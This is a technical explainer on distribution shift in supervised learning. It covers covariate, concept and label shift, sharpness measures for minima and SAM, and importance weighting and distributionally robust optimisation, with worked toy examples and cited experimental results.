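# Distribution shift, robust training and the choice between flat and sharp minima

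## What is a feature shift, and what is a sharp minimum?

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labelled examples and then uses it on new inputs. The standard theory assumes that both come from the same probability distribution. Often they do not, and this difference between the training data and the data a model is used on is called distribution shift. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a recommender system trained on users in the United States that has to serve countries with other tastes, and an image classifier trained mostly on photographs that has to recognise paintings. Accuracy tends to fall in such cases, sometimes badly.

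The problem has reopened an older question about which solution to prefer when a large neural network can fit its training examples equally well in many different ways. The usual advice is to prefer a flat minimum, a solution whose training loss barely rises when the weights change slightly, over a sharp minimum, whose loss rises steeply. Most of the early evidence for this advice came from test data that resembled the training data. Under a distribution shift, it is less clear which is better. Some arguments favour flat minima, but sharper ones have done better in some experiments.

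### Changes in the inputs and changes in the labels

Write x for an input and y for its label. The joint distribution of the two factors as

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x),$$

where p(x) gives how often each input turns up and p(y|x) gives the label's probabilities once the input is known. Either factor can change.

In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a hospital fits a model of hip-fracture risk to patients of all ages and a nursing home then adopts it. The patients are now much older, but an eighty-year-old with a given bone density is as likely to break a hip as before. In a concept shift, p(y|x) changes. Suppose a model of house prices was fitted to last decade's sales. Houses with the same floor area and number of bedrooms now sell for different prices.

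Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) give a numerical example in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. Their training inputs are single numbers that cluster around −2 and 2, and the probability of a positive label is 1/(1 + exp(−x/0.2)), which is close to a step at zero. If the clusters move to −1 and 1 but the curve doesn't change, this is a covariate shift, and a model that learned the step is still right on nearly all inputs. It is a concept shift if the clusters stay at −2 and 2 but the curve becomes a hump, so that positive labels are likely only in a band around zero. The same model is then wrong on about half its inputs.

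The example also shows how a pure covariate shift harms performance. The best prediction at each input stays the same, so a model that was right everywhere would perform just as well. But the shift changes how much each of a model's mistakes counts, because most inputs may now fall in a region that had few training inputs and where the model was always poor.

Authors define these terms differently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one definition of covariate shift in the literature that requires p(y|x) to change, the opposite of its usual meaning. Their own definition of concept shift requires p(x) to stay fixed, and they set aside the case where both factors change as too hard to solve at the time. Later work mostly uses "concept shift" for any change in p(y|x), whether or not p(x) changes. This wider sense is more useful because real shifts tend to mix the two. *Benchmarking Distribution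 Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) adds label shift, a change in the overall label frequencies p(y). Because p(y) is the average of p(y|x) over p(x), it can change only if at least one of those factors does. According to the same paper, nobody can compute the true size of any of these shifts from a finite sample. Its measures are proxies that are useful for exploring a data set but cannot prove which kind of shift caused a drop in accuracy.

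### Raw inputs and computed features

In this literature, "feature" can mean either a measured input variable, such as a pixel or a patient's age, or an intermediate quantity that a network computes from the input. A shift in one does not always mean a shift in the other. For example, a new camera with a slightly warmer tint changes almost every pixel, but a network whose internal features respond to outlines may still compute nearly the same values.

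A covariate shift in the raw inputs can even become a concept shift in the computed features. Let h be the feature that a network computes from x. Then

$$p(y \mid h) = \int p(y \mid x)\,p(x \mid h)\,dx.$$

The first factor under the integral stays fixed in a covariate shift, but the second depends on how common the various inputs are, so p(y|h) can still change. For example, suppose a classifier learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds using pictures in which waterbirds nearly always appear over water. Someone who looks at the whole picture can see what kind of bird it is, wherever the photo was taken. But if the network computes only "blue background", and the new pictures show ducks in car parks, the relation between feature and label has changed. The background was a spurious feature, because it predicted the label in the training data but not in the shifted data.

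Yu and colleagues present a small model of this kind, in which a parameter E differs between environments. The invariant feature is Gaussian with variance E², the label equals that feature plus further noise of variance E², and the spurious feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1. A regression of the label on the invariant feature has slope 1 in every environment. A regression on the spurious feature alone has slope 2E²/(2E² + 1), which is about 0.95 when E = 3 and 0.67 when E = 1. A regression on the spurious feature fitted where E is large will therefore give that feature too much weight where E is small.

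### Inputs that the training data never reached

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that have some chance of occurring under it. So far, the test inputs have been more or less common than in training, but all of them could have occurred in training. When test inputs fall outside the training support, the training examples no longer determine the right answer, and the model's predictions depend on its architecture, its starting weights and other incidental details of training.

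Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, separate this error from the rest. They assume noise-free labels, with a true labelling function $f_S$ for the training source and $f_T$ for the test target. Let $\bar f_S$ be the average prediction of networks trained on the source, and suppose that these networks fit the source well. The squared bias on the target, meaning the squared error of that average prediction, is then approximately

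$$\int_{\text{both}} (f_T - f_S)^2\,p_T(x)\,dx \;+\; \int_{\text{target only}} (f_T - \bar f_S)^2\,p_T(x)\,dx.$$

The integral over inputs that occur in both the training and target data is the concept shift. The integral over inputs that occur only in the target data is the support mismatch, which compares the true outputs with whatever the trained networks output. Ramé and colleagues show, for very wide networks and under simplifying assumptions, that separate training runs disagree more as the target inputs move away from the training inputs.

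Support mismatch also causes a problem for the definitions. Outside the training support, p(x) is zero, so the training p(y|x) is zero divided by zero, and asking whether it has changed is meaningless. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) raises this objection to the usual measure of concept shift and proposes a replacement that remains well defined and can be estimated from samples.

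The size of a mismatch depends on whether it is measured in pixels or in a network's features. Photographs and paintings scarcely overlap in pixel space, because hardly any painting has a pixel pattern that a camera would produce. The mismatch is much smaller in the features of a network that computes similar ones from a painted dog and a photographed dog, and Ramé and colleagues suggest pretraining as a way to get such features. But Yu and colleagues point out that no model can cope with test data that bear no resemblance to its training data.

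### The training loss as a surface

The other half of the subject concerns the weights. Collect all of a network's weights in one long vector w. For a training set S of n examples, the training loss is

$$L_S(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i; w),\, y_i\big),$$

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction on one example. Training that minimises this average is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises instead the worst average loss over a stated set of possible test distributions.

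With only two weights one could plot the loss as the height of a landscape over a plane. Around any point, a small change ε in the weights alters the height by approximately

$$L_S(w+\varepsilon) - L_S(w) \approx \varepsilon^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^\top H\,\varepsilon.$$

Here g is the gradient (the slope in each direction) and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so only the curvature term remains. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions.

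To compare two minima, researchers have to boil this matrix down to a single number. One choice is the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues: add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation ρ to every weight, and the loss rises on average by ρ²/2 times the trace. Another is the largest eigenvalue, which gives the curvature in the steepest direction only. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, work with the worst rise in loss within a fixed radius ρ,

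$$\max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_2 \le \rho} L_S(w+\varepsilon) - L_S(w),$$

which at a minimum, for small ρ, comes to ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue.

These numbers can rank two minima in opposite orders. If one network of 100 weights has a curvature of 10 in a single direction and none elsewhere, and another has a curvature of 1 in all 100 directions, the first is ten times as sharp by its largest eigenvalue but a tenth as sharp by its trace. Large models also often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) note in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that at such a point, the worst rise in loss within a small radius depends mostly on the slope and has little to do with curvature.

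### Why there is a choice of minima at all

An interpolator is a model that fits every training example with zero loss. Fitting n examples exactly puts n conditions on the weights. A large network has far more than n weights, so its interpolators typically form a surface of weight settings instead of isolated points. In a linear model with squared loss, all interpolators are equally sharp because the Hessian depends only on the data. Networks multiply weights together across layers, so the curvature varies from one interpolator to another.

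A toy version of a model that Andriushchenko and colleagues analyse is enough to see it. Let the input have two measured features and let the prediction be

$$f(x) = u_1 v_1 x_1 + u_2 v_2 x_2.$$

Suppose we train the model with squared error on a single example, x = (1, 2) with label 2. Let β₁ = u₁v₁ and β₂ = u₂v₂. Any weights with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 have zero loss. One such interpolator uses only x₁, with β = (2, 0), and another uses only x₂, with β = (0, 1). Each is flattest when its products are split evenly between their two weights, and even then the second is twice as sharp as the first. At x = (1, 0), the first predicts 2 and the second predicts 0, and the training example doesn't determine which is right.

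Foret and colleagues designed sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to steer this choice. SAM minimises the loss at the worst nearby weights instead of at the current ones. Finding the worst point exactly would be slow, so each update takes a short cut in two steps:

$$\varepsilon_t = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L_S(w_t)}{\lVert\nabla L_S(w_t)\rVert_2}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t\big(\nabla L_S(w_t + \varepsilon_t) + \lambda w_t\big).$$

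The algorithm moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, then returns to the starting point and uses that gradient to take a descent step. The constant α is the learning rate, and λ sets the strength of an ordinary penalty on large weights. In practice, both steps use the loss on a small batch of examples. Each update takes two gradient computations instead of one, so Foret and colleagues allowed the ordinary training runs in their comparisons twice as many passes through the data. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that for two-layer networks, whether flatness explains why a solution predicts well on fresh data from the same distribution depends on the data and the architecture.

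### The same model, flat or sharp at will

All the measures so far have a defect, and an even smaller model is enough to expose it. Let f(x) = uvx, with one training example x = 1 and label 1, so that the loss is (uv − 1)². Every point on the curve uv = 1 has zero loss. The Hessian there is

$$H = 2\begin{pmatrix} v^2 & 1 \\ 1 & u^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0 (along the curve) and 2(u² + v²) (across it). At (u, v) = (1, 1) the larger eigenvalue is 4. Now replace (u, v) by (au, v/a). With a = 3 the eigenvalue is about 18, and with a = 10 it is about 200. The product uv has not changed, so the model makes the same prediction as before on every possible input.

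Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that real networks have the same freedom. The most common unit in such networks, the rectifier, outputs max(0, z), so multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number a and dividing its outgoing weights by a leaves the network's function unchanged. They used this to prove that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian can be rescaled, without changing the function, so that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue exceeds any chosen bound. Rescaling can also increase the worst rise in loss within a fixed radius. If the first layer is shrunk enough, a perturbation within that radius can set all its weights to zero, which leaves a network that gives the same output for every input. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region also fails, because that volume is infinite for every minimum,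 making them all equally flat.

For any sharp solution that predicts badly, there may be a flat one that predicts well, but there is also another solution that is sharper than both and predicts exactly as well as the flat one. Raw sharpness therefore cannot fully explain why some solutions predict well.

The defect also affects SAM. In the uvx model, ordinary gradient descent with very small steps keeps u² − v² constant, so any initial imbalance between u and v persists. SAM's steps shrink this difference while the loss is above zero. Some of SAM's flattening may therefore come from rebalancing the weights without changing any prediction.

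### Adaptive sharpness

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, repaired the definition by letting each weight move in proportion to its own size. A weight of 3 may then move nine times as far as a weight of 1/3. In the notation of Andriushchenko and colleagues, worst-case adaptive sharpness is

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \odot |w|^{-1}\rVert_p \le \rho} L_S(w+\delta) - L_S(w),$$

where δ ⊙ |w|⁻¹ means that one divides each entry of the perturbation δ by the size of the matching weight, and p fixes how one measures length. Average-case adaptive sharpness replaces the maximum by an average over Gaussian noise whose standard deviation, for each weight, is ρ times that weight's size. In practice Andriushchenko and colleagues average both quantities over batches of training points.

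At a minimum and for small ρ, these definitions amount to the trace or the largest eigenvalue of a rescaled Hessian, in which the entry for weights i and j is multiplied by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. For the uvx model, every entry of the rescaled matrix is 2 at every point on the curve, including (1, 1) and (3, 1/3). Its trace and largest eigenvalue are therefore both 4 at every point, and the objection of Dinh and colleagues no longer applies.

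Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's output scores. If the classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its scores by a constant above 1 lowers both the usual loss and the adaptive sharpness without changing which class it picks. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also compute sharpness after normalising the scores.

Adaptive sharpness can also prefer a different model. The table returns to the example with two features and adds an interpolator that uses both.

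| β₁, β₂ | Trace of the Hessian | Trace of the rescaled Hessian | Prediction at x = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| 1, ½ | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The flattest solution is the one that uses x₁ alone under the plain measure, and the mixture under the adaptive measure. (With a single training example, the largest eigenvalue equals the trace, so it doesn't matter which of the two is used.) Andriushchenko and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the general version of this model, where the data determine which definition of sharpness is informative. Average-case adaptive sharpness, suitably scaled, equals the sum of the sizes of the β's, and a small sum is a good sign when only a few features matter. Worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest single β, which is the better guide when many features matter about equally.

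### Sharpness belongs to a data set

Every formula above contains L_S, the loss on a particular set of examples, so sharpness depends on both the weights and the data set, which is normally the training set. In the uvx model with u = v = 1, the Hessian's trace is 4 if the one example is x = 1 with label 1, and 36 if it is x = 3 with label 3, although the same weights fit both examples perfectly. Andriushchenko and colleagues always measure sharpness on the same training points, and compare only models with the same architecture, because otherwise they would be comparing different surfaces. The shifted test data are not used in the measurement. They have their own loss surface, and a point in the middle of a broad valley on the training surface may lie on a steep slope of the test surface.

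Experiments usually use Kendall's rank correlation, τ, to check whether sharpness and test error rise together across many trained models. Each pair of models scores +1 if the sharper one has the higher error and −1 if it has the lower, and τ is the average score. A τ of +1 means the sharper model always has the higher error, −1 means it always has the lower, and 0 means there is no relation. Kwon and colleagues compared sharpness with the gap between test and training loss on unshifted data, and obtained a τ of 0.174 for plain sharpness and 0.636 for adaptive sharpness.

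## What can a learner train for when test features will differ?

ERM gives every training example the same weight. This makes sense if the test data will resemble the training data, because the average training loss is then a reasonable guide to the average test loss. If the test inputs will follow another distribution, a learner can minimise a different average. The choice depends on how much the learner knows about the shift.

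### Reweighting for a known shift

Suppose we know both input distributions, and the shift is a covariate shift, so that p(y|x) stays the same. Write θ for the network's weights, since w will now stand for the weight of a training example. The expected test loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\ell] = \iint \ell\big(f(x;\theta), y\big)\,p(y\mid x)\,p_{\text{test}}(x)\,dx\,dy.$$

Multiplying and dividing by p_train(x) turns this into an average over the training distribution:

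$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w(x)\,\ell\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}.$$

A weighted average of the training losses therefore estimates the test loss without labelled test data. This method is called importance weighting, and the usual reference for it under covariate shift is Shimodaira (2000). Byrd and Lipton explain in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) that under label shift the weights are p_test(y)/p_train(y) instead. The division fails where p_train(x) is zero, so no choice of weights can correct for a support mismatch.

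Suppose 90% of the patients in a hospital's training data are under 65 and 10% are older, but the model will serve a population split 50/50. Each younger patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each older one gets 0.5/0.1 = 5, so one older patient counts as much as nine younger ones.

This makes the estimate noisier. If individual losses have variance σ², the plain average of n losses has variance σ²/n, while the weighted average has variance σ²Σwᵢ²/n². Setting the latter equal to σ²/n_eff gives the effective sample size,

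$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.56^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360$$

for 1,000 patients. If only 1% of the training patients were older, the weights would be about 0.5 and 50, and the 1,000 patients would be worth about 40.

Weighting also changes the fitted model only when the model must trade error on some inputs against error on others. Suppose the label is 0 for every younger patient and 1 for every older one, and the model must output the same number for everyone. Minimising the squared error gives 0.1 without weights and 0.5 with them. But a model that can use the patient's age will output 0 for the young and 1 for the old with or without weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that Shimodaira had already warned that weights may have no effect if the model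 family contains the true relation between input and label.

### Preparing for the worst of several test distributions

Often nobody knows p_test. DRO replaces it with a set 𝒬 of possible test distributions and solves

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(f(x;\theta), y)\big].$$

Suppose the hospital can choose between two models. Model A has an average loss of 0.1 on younger patients and 1.0 on older ones, and model B has 0.3 and 0.4.

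| Patients at test time | Loss of model A | Loss of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% younger, 10% older | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 50% younger, 50% older | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Worst possible mixture | 1.0 | 0.4 |

ERM selects model A, while importance weighting for the 50/50 population and DRO over all mixtures both select model B. Model A is better when older patients make up less than a quarter of the test population, so if the shift never happens, DRO's choice has an average loss 0.12 higher than A's.

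### Divergence balls and shifts in the inputs alone

The most general way to define 𝒬 is to include every distribution close enough to the training distribution P. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) describes the common version, which includes a distribution Q if some divergence D(Q‖P) is at most ρ and Q gives zero probability to anything that has zero probability under P. This set contains every sufficiently mild reweighting of P, including some concept shifts, but no distribution that produces inputs outside the support of P.

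One choice is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (w − 1)² under P, where w is now the ratio of Q to P. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst expected loss in the ball is at most

$$\text{mean loss} + \sqrt{\rho} \times \text{standard deviation of the loss},$$

and it reaches this value if the weights needed to attain it are all non-negative. The 50/50 population is at a divergence of 0.9 × 0.44² + 0.1 × 4² ≈ 1.78 from the hospital's training data. If every patient in an age group has the same loss, the formula with ρ = 1.78 gives 0.55 for model A and 0.35 for model B, exactly as in the table.

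But real losses vary within a group, so the worst distribution in the ball also concentrates on the hardest patients of each age, which can make a divergence ball far too pessimistic. Another version, conditional value at risk, allows any weights up to 1/α, so the worst case is the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. Suppose a tenth of the labels are wrong at random and each wrong label produces a loss of 1. With α = 0.1, even a model that has learned the true relation perfectly gets a worst-case loss of 1, because all the weight can go to the mislabelled examples.

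In 2019, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong avoided this problem by letting only the distribution of the inputs (covariates) change. The set contains every subpopulation above a chosen size, and p(y|x) stays fixed. In the example with wrong labels, the expected loss is 0.1 at every input, so the worst case is also 0.1. A data set rarely contains the same input twice, so the method has to estimate the expected loss at an input from similar inputs, assuming that the expected loss varies smoothly.

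There are two common ways to train against a divergence ball. One computes the worst weights for the current model and then takes descent steps on the weighted loss. The other turns the inner maximisation into a minimisation. For conditional value at risk, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta,\,\beta}\; \beta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(0,\, \ell - \beta)\big],$$

where β is a threshold that training adjusts along with θ. Only examples whose loss is above the threshold affect the gradient for θ.

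### Wasserstein balls

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. If a new camera changes every picture by 0.1 in pixel space, the Wasserstein distance between old and new pictures is at most 0.1, even if no new picture occurred under the old distribution. A Wasserstein ball around the training distribution can therefore include test distributions whose inputs lie outside the training support but near it. To train against such a ball, a typical algorithm moves each training input to a nearby point where the loss is higher, with a penalty for the distance moved, and then updates the network on the moved inputs.

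The same distance gives a guarantee for ordinary training. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, moving the data by an average distance d changes the expected loss by at most Ld. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) uses this fact to bound how far ERM's expected test loss can exceed the lowest loss achievable on the target:

$$L \cdot d_W(P_S, P_T) + (J_S - J_T) + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

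Here P_S and P_T are the source and target distributions, d_W is the Wasserstein distance between them, and J_S and J_T are the lowest expected losses achievable on P_S and P_T. More training data shrinks only the last term. L measures how steeply the loss changes with the data, not with the weights.

### Known groups

Sometimes we know which shifts to fear. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into groups and let 𝒬 contain all mixtures of those groups. The worst mixture always puts all its weight on one group, so the objective reduces to

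$$\min_\theta\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[\ell(f(x;\theta), y)\big],$$

where P_g is the distribution within group g. This is group DRO. It covers any change in the proportions of the groups, however large, but no change within a group and no new group. The learner has to know the group of every training example, though not of the test examples.

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group. After drawing an example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by the exponential of a small constant times the loss, rescales all group weights to sum to 1, and takes a gradient step on θ scaled by that group's weight. Training takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. For convex losses, the gap between the worst-group loss and its minimum shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps.

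Training with fixed weights can't always match group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the group DRO solution is among the minimisers of the weighted loss for some choice of fixed weights. But they also construct a non-convex example with two data points in which every choice of weights gives a worst-case loss of 1.0, while DRO finds a compromise with a worst-case loss of 0.6.

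### Group DRO in practice

Sagawa and colleagues used three tasks with a known spurious feature. In Waterbirds, a data set they built by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds, the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the model has to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, it has to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" often signal a contradiction in the training data. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 image network and the language model BERT, and measured test accuracy on the group where it was lowest.

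| Worst-group accuracy, ERM / group DRO | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | not reported |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

With standard training, both methods fitted nearly every training example, even in the smallest groups, but failed on many test examples from those groups. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brings no improvement under these conditions. That is true of CelebA and nearly true of MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO was ahead by 17 points.

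The large gains came with strong regularisation, which stops the network from fitting the training set perfectly. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times its usual strength, so the network had to make some training errors. Errors on a rare group barely affect the average loss that ERM minimises, and ERM's worst-group training accuracy fell to 36%, while group DRO's stayed at 97.5%. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty did not. To allow for overfitting in small groups, they also added a term to each group's loss, proportional to one over the square root of the group's size. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

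Drawing training examples equally often from each group is simpler than group DRO and came close to it on the image tasks. Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods after tuning them all over the same range of penalties and stopping times. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% with equal sampling, 91.4% with group DRO and 63.7% with ERM. On CelebA, it was 83.3%, 88.9% and 47.8%, respectively. Group DRO's min-max objective made a big difference over equal sampling only on MultiNLI, where it reached 77.7% against 64.8%.

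Later comparisons on other data have been less favourable to specialised methods than these older results. Zhai and colleagues cite two broad comparisons on realistic data in which importance weighting and DRO mostly failed to beat ERM. *When Shift Happens* (January 2026) still starts from the premise that ERM can match or outperform the best specialised methods. It attributes this to hidden confounding, where an unmeasured variable affects both the inputs and the label. An input that doesn't cause the label may then still be useful, because it can carry information about the unmeasured variable.

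### When plain ERM does well

Zheng and Teng (2026) offer another explanation in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, arguing that ERM learns the stable relation between inputs and label when the training data come from sources, or domains, that differ greatly from one another.

The main experiment uses Colored MNIST, in which a network classifies handwritten digits into two classes. The experimenters flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a network that classifies perfectly by shape is right only 75% of the time. They also colour each digit to match its label, except with probability e, which varies between domains. When trained on domains with e = 0.1 and 0.2, ERM got 28.3% right in an unseen domain with e = 0.9, where colour usually indicates the wrong class. When trained on e = 0.1 and 0.5, it got 49.5%. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features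 that support the same best classifier in every domain, rose from 15.2% to 57.4%. A network trained on grey images got 64.5%. ERM therefore improved a great deal, but it still relied on colour and did worse than IRM.

The difference between the domains probably didn't cause ERM's improvement, though. ERM pools its training data, so with two domains of equal size it trains only on their average. In the pooled data, colour matches the label 85% of the time for the narrower pair of domains and 70% for the wider pair, while shape matches it 75% of the time for both. Widening the gap therefore also made shape the better predictor. Two identical domains with e = 0.3 would give ERM the same training distribution as domains with e = 0.1 and e = 0.5.

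The same objection applies to their regression experiment, in which a spurious feature equals the label plus noise whose variance differs between domains. Widening the range of variances from 1–3 to 1–30 brings the pooled fit much closer to the true model, but a single domain with a variance of 15.5 would do the same. Their theorem on several domains doesn't isolate the cause either, because it assumes an upper limit on how much the domains differ, which identical domains always satisfy.

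The experiments do support the narrower claim that ERM can do well if the pooled training data make the spurious feature a weak predictor, and collecting varied domains is one way to do this. But variety doesn't guarantee success. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) argues that ERM can fail even when the target is a mixture of the training domains. Its bound on the target loss adds the training loss to a Wasserstein distance between features the network computes. ERM minimises only the training loss, and it can increase the distance by learning shortcuts that work only in particular domains.

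### Reweighting a loss that is already zero

Group DRO's need for regularisation has a simple cause. An interpolator has ℓᵢ = 0 for every training example, so for any weights qᵢ,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i = 0.$$

An interpolator has zero loss on every training example, so its loss is zero under any reweighting of them, including the worst. Every interpolator therefore minimizes ERM, importance weighting, group DRO and DRO over a divergence ball around the training set, and these objectives cannot rank one interpolator above another. DRO over a Wasserstein ball can, because the ball includes inputs outside the training set, on which interpolators can differ.

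The effect of weights is less clear in classification, because the usual cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero. Even after a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower the loss further by scaling up its output scores, so weights could still influence the final result. Byrd and Lipton tested this by training a network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they no longer had a clear relation to that number. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of the test pictures on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%).

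They found the same pattern with BERT on pairs of sentences, although its predictions took over 100 passes through the data to settle and people normally fine-tune it for three or four. So in much ordinary practice, training may stop while the example weights still affect the predictions. A penalty on large network parameters restored some of the example weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Discarding examples from one class, instead of giving them less weight, also had a lasting effect on the predictions, because it changes which examples the network has to fit.

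Theory explains the result for linear classifiers. If some boundary separates the classes perfectly, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss converges in direction to the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training example. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and copies of a point don't move that boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formalizes this effect. According to Wang and colleagues, it extends to non-linear networks under suitable conditions.

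Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for squared error that also covers example weights that change during training, as in DRO. In a linear model, each example's gradient is a multiple of its input vector, so every update moves θ along a combination of the training inputs, whatever the example weights are. If those inputs are linearly independent, training from a given starting point can reach only one interpolator. For example, if the only training example is x = (1, 2) with label 2 and training starts from zero, every update is a multiple of (1, 2), and the only interpolator it can reach is θ = (0.4, 0.8). For very wide networks, they show that ERM and a broad class of reweighting methods end up with nearly the same predictions if the learning rate is small and every example's weight settles at a positive value. A penalty on large parameters changes this only if it is strong enough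 to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

Wang and colleagues replied that the shape of the loss is to blame, and not the ability to interpolate. Let m be the margin by which a classifier gets an example right. For large m the cross-entropy loss is close to e⁻ᵐ, and a weight w changes it to

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}.$$

The weight therefore acts like a fixed reduction in the margin. A weight of 5 reduces it by about 1.6, which becomes negligible as training pushes the margins towards infinity. With a loss that shrinks in inverse proportion to the margin, an example with weight 5 needs five times the margin of an unweighted example to reach the same loss, however large the margins become. Wang and colleagues proved that with such a loss the weights permanently affect the direction of a linear classifier. In one model of data with very unequal class sizes, the classifier with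 the largest margin is wrong at least an eighth of the time, while their weighted classifier's error can go to zero. The best weight in that model is about the cube of the ratio between the class sizes, far larger than the ratio itself, which standard importance weighting would use.

Their experiments on networks trained to perfect training accuracy agreed with the theory. On an unbalanced set of cats and dogs and on a small sample of CelebA, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9%. But on the cats and dogs, an existing method that adjusts the output scores for each class was 2% better after thorough tuning.

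Every interpolator has the same score under the robust objective, so reweighting can influence which one a network reaches only through the path that training takes. Which one it reaches depends on the tail of the loss, the starting weights and the stopping time.

### Perturbing the data or the weights

SAM also solves a min-max problem, but what it perturbs is different:

$$\text{DRO:}\;\; \min_\theta \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(\theta)\big], \qquad\qquad \text{SAM:}\;\; \min_\theta \max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_2 \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[\ell(\theta + \varepsilon)\big].$$

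DRO perturbs the data distribution with the network's weights fixed, while SAM perturbs the weights with the training distribution P̂ fixed. Kim, Lim and Song (2022), in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, object that group DRO considers the loss only at the current weights, not at nearby ones. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Generalization against Photon-Limited Corruptions via Worst-Case Sharpness Minimization*, found that sharpness was higher on the more heavily corrupted images, which were also the rarest in training. Both papers combine the two kinds of perturbation in one method.

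The earlier example, with two features and the single training point x = (1, 2), shows how much the choice of perturbation matters. The table gives the worst loss under each kind of perturbation for the same three interpolators, each in its flattest form. If the input moves a distance r, the prediction changes by at most r times the length of the coefficient vector β, and the loss is the square of that change. For small ρ, the last column is again ρ²/2 times the Hessian's largest eigenvalue.

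| β₁, β₂ | Any reweighting of the data | Input moves by r | Weights move by ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 0 | 4r² | 4ρ² |
| 1, ½ | 0 | 1.25r² | 6ρ² |
| 0, 1 | 0 | r² | 8ρ² |

Reweighting doesn't distinguish between the three models. Robustness to changes in the input favours the model that uses only x₂, because x₂ is the larger input and a small coefficient on it is enough to fit the label, which makes the prediction less sensitive to those changes. Robustness to changes in the model's weights favours the model that uses only x₁, because any change in the weights attached to x₂ is multiplied by 2.

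SAM can therefore affect which of the models that fit the training data exactly training finds, while reweighting cannot. But its formula doesn't account for which inputs will be more common at test time or which feature will keep its relation to the label.

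## How strong is the case for flat minima without a shift?

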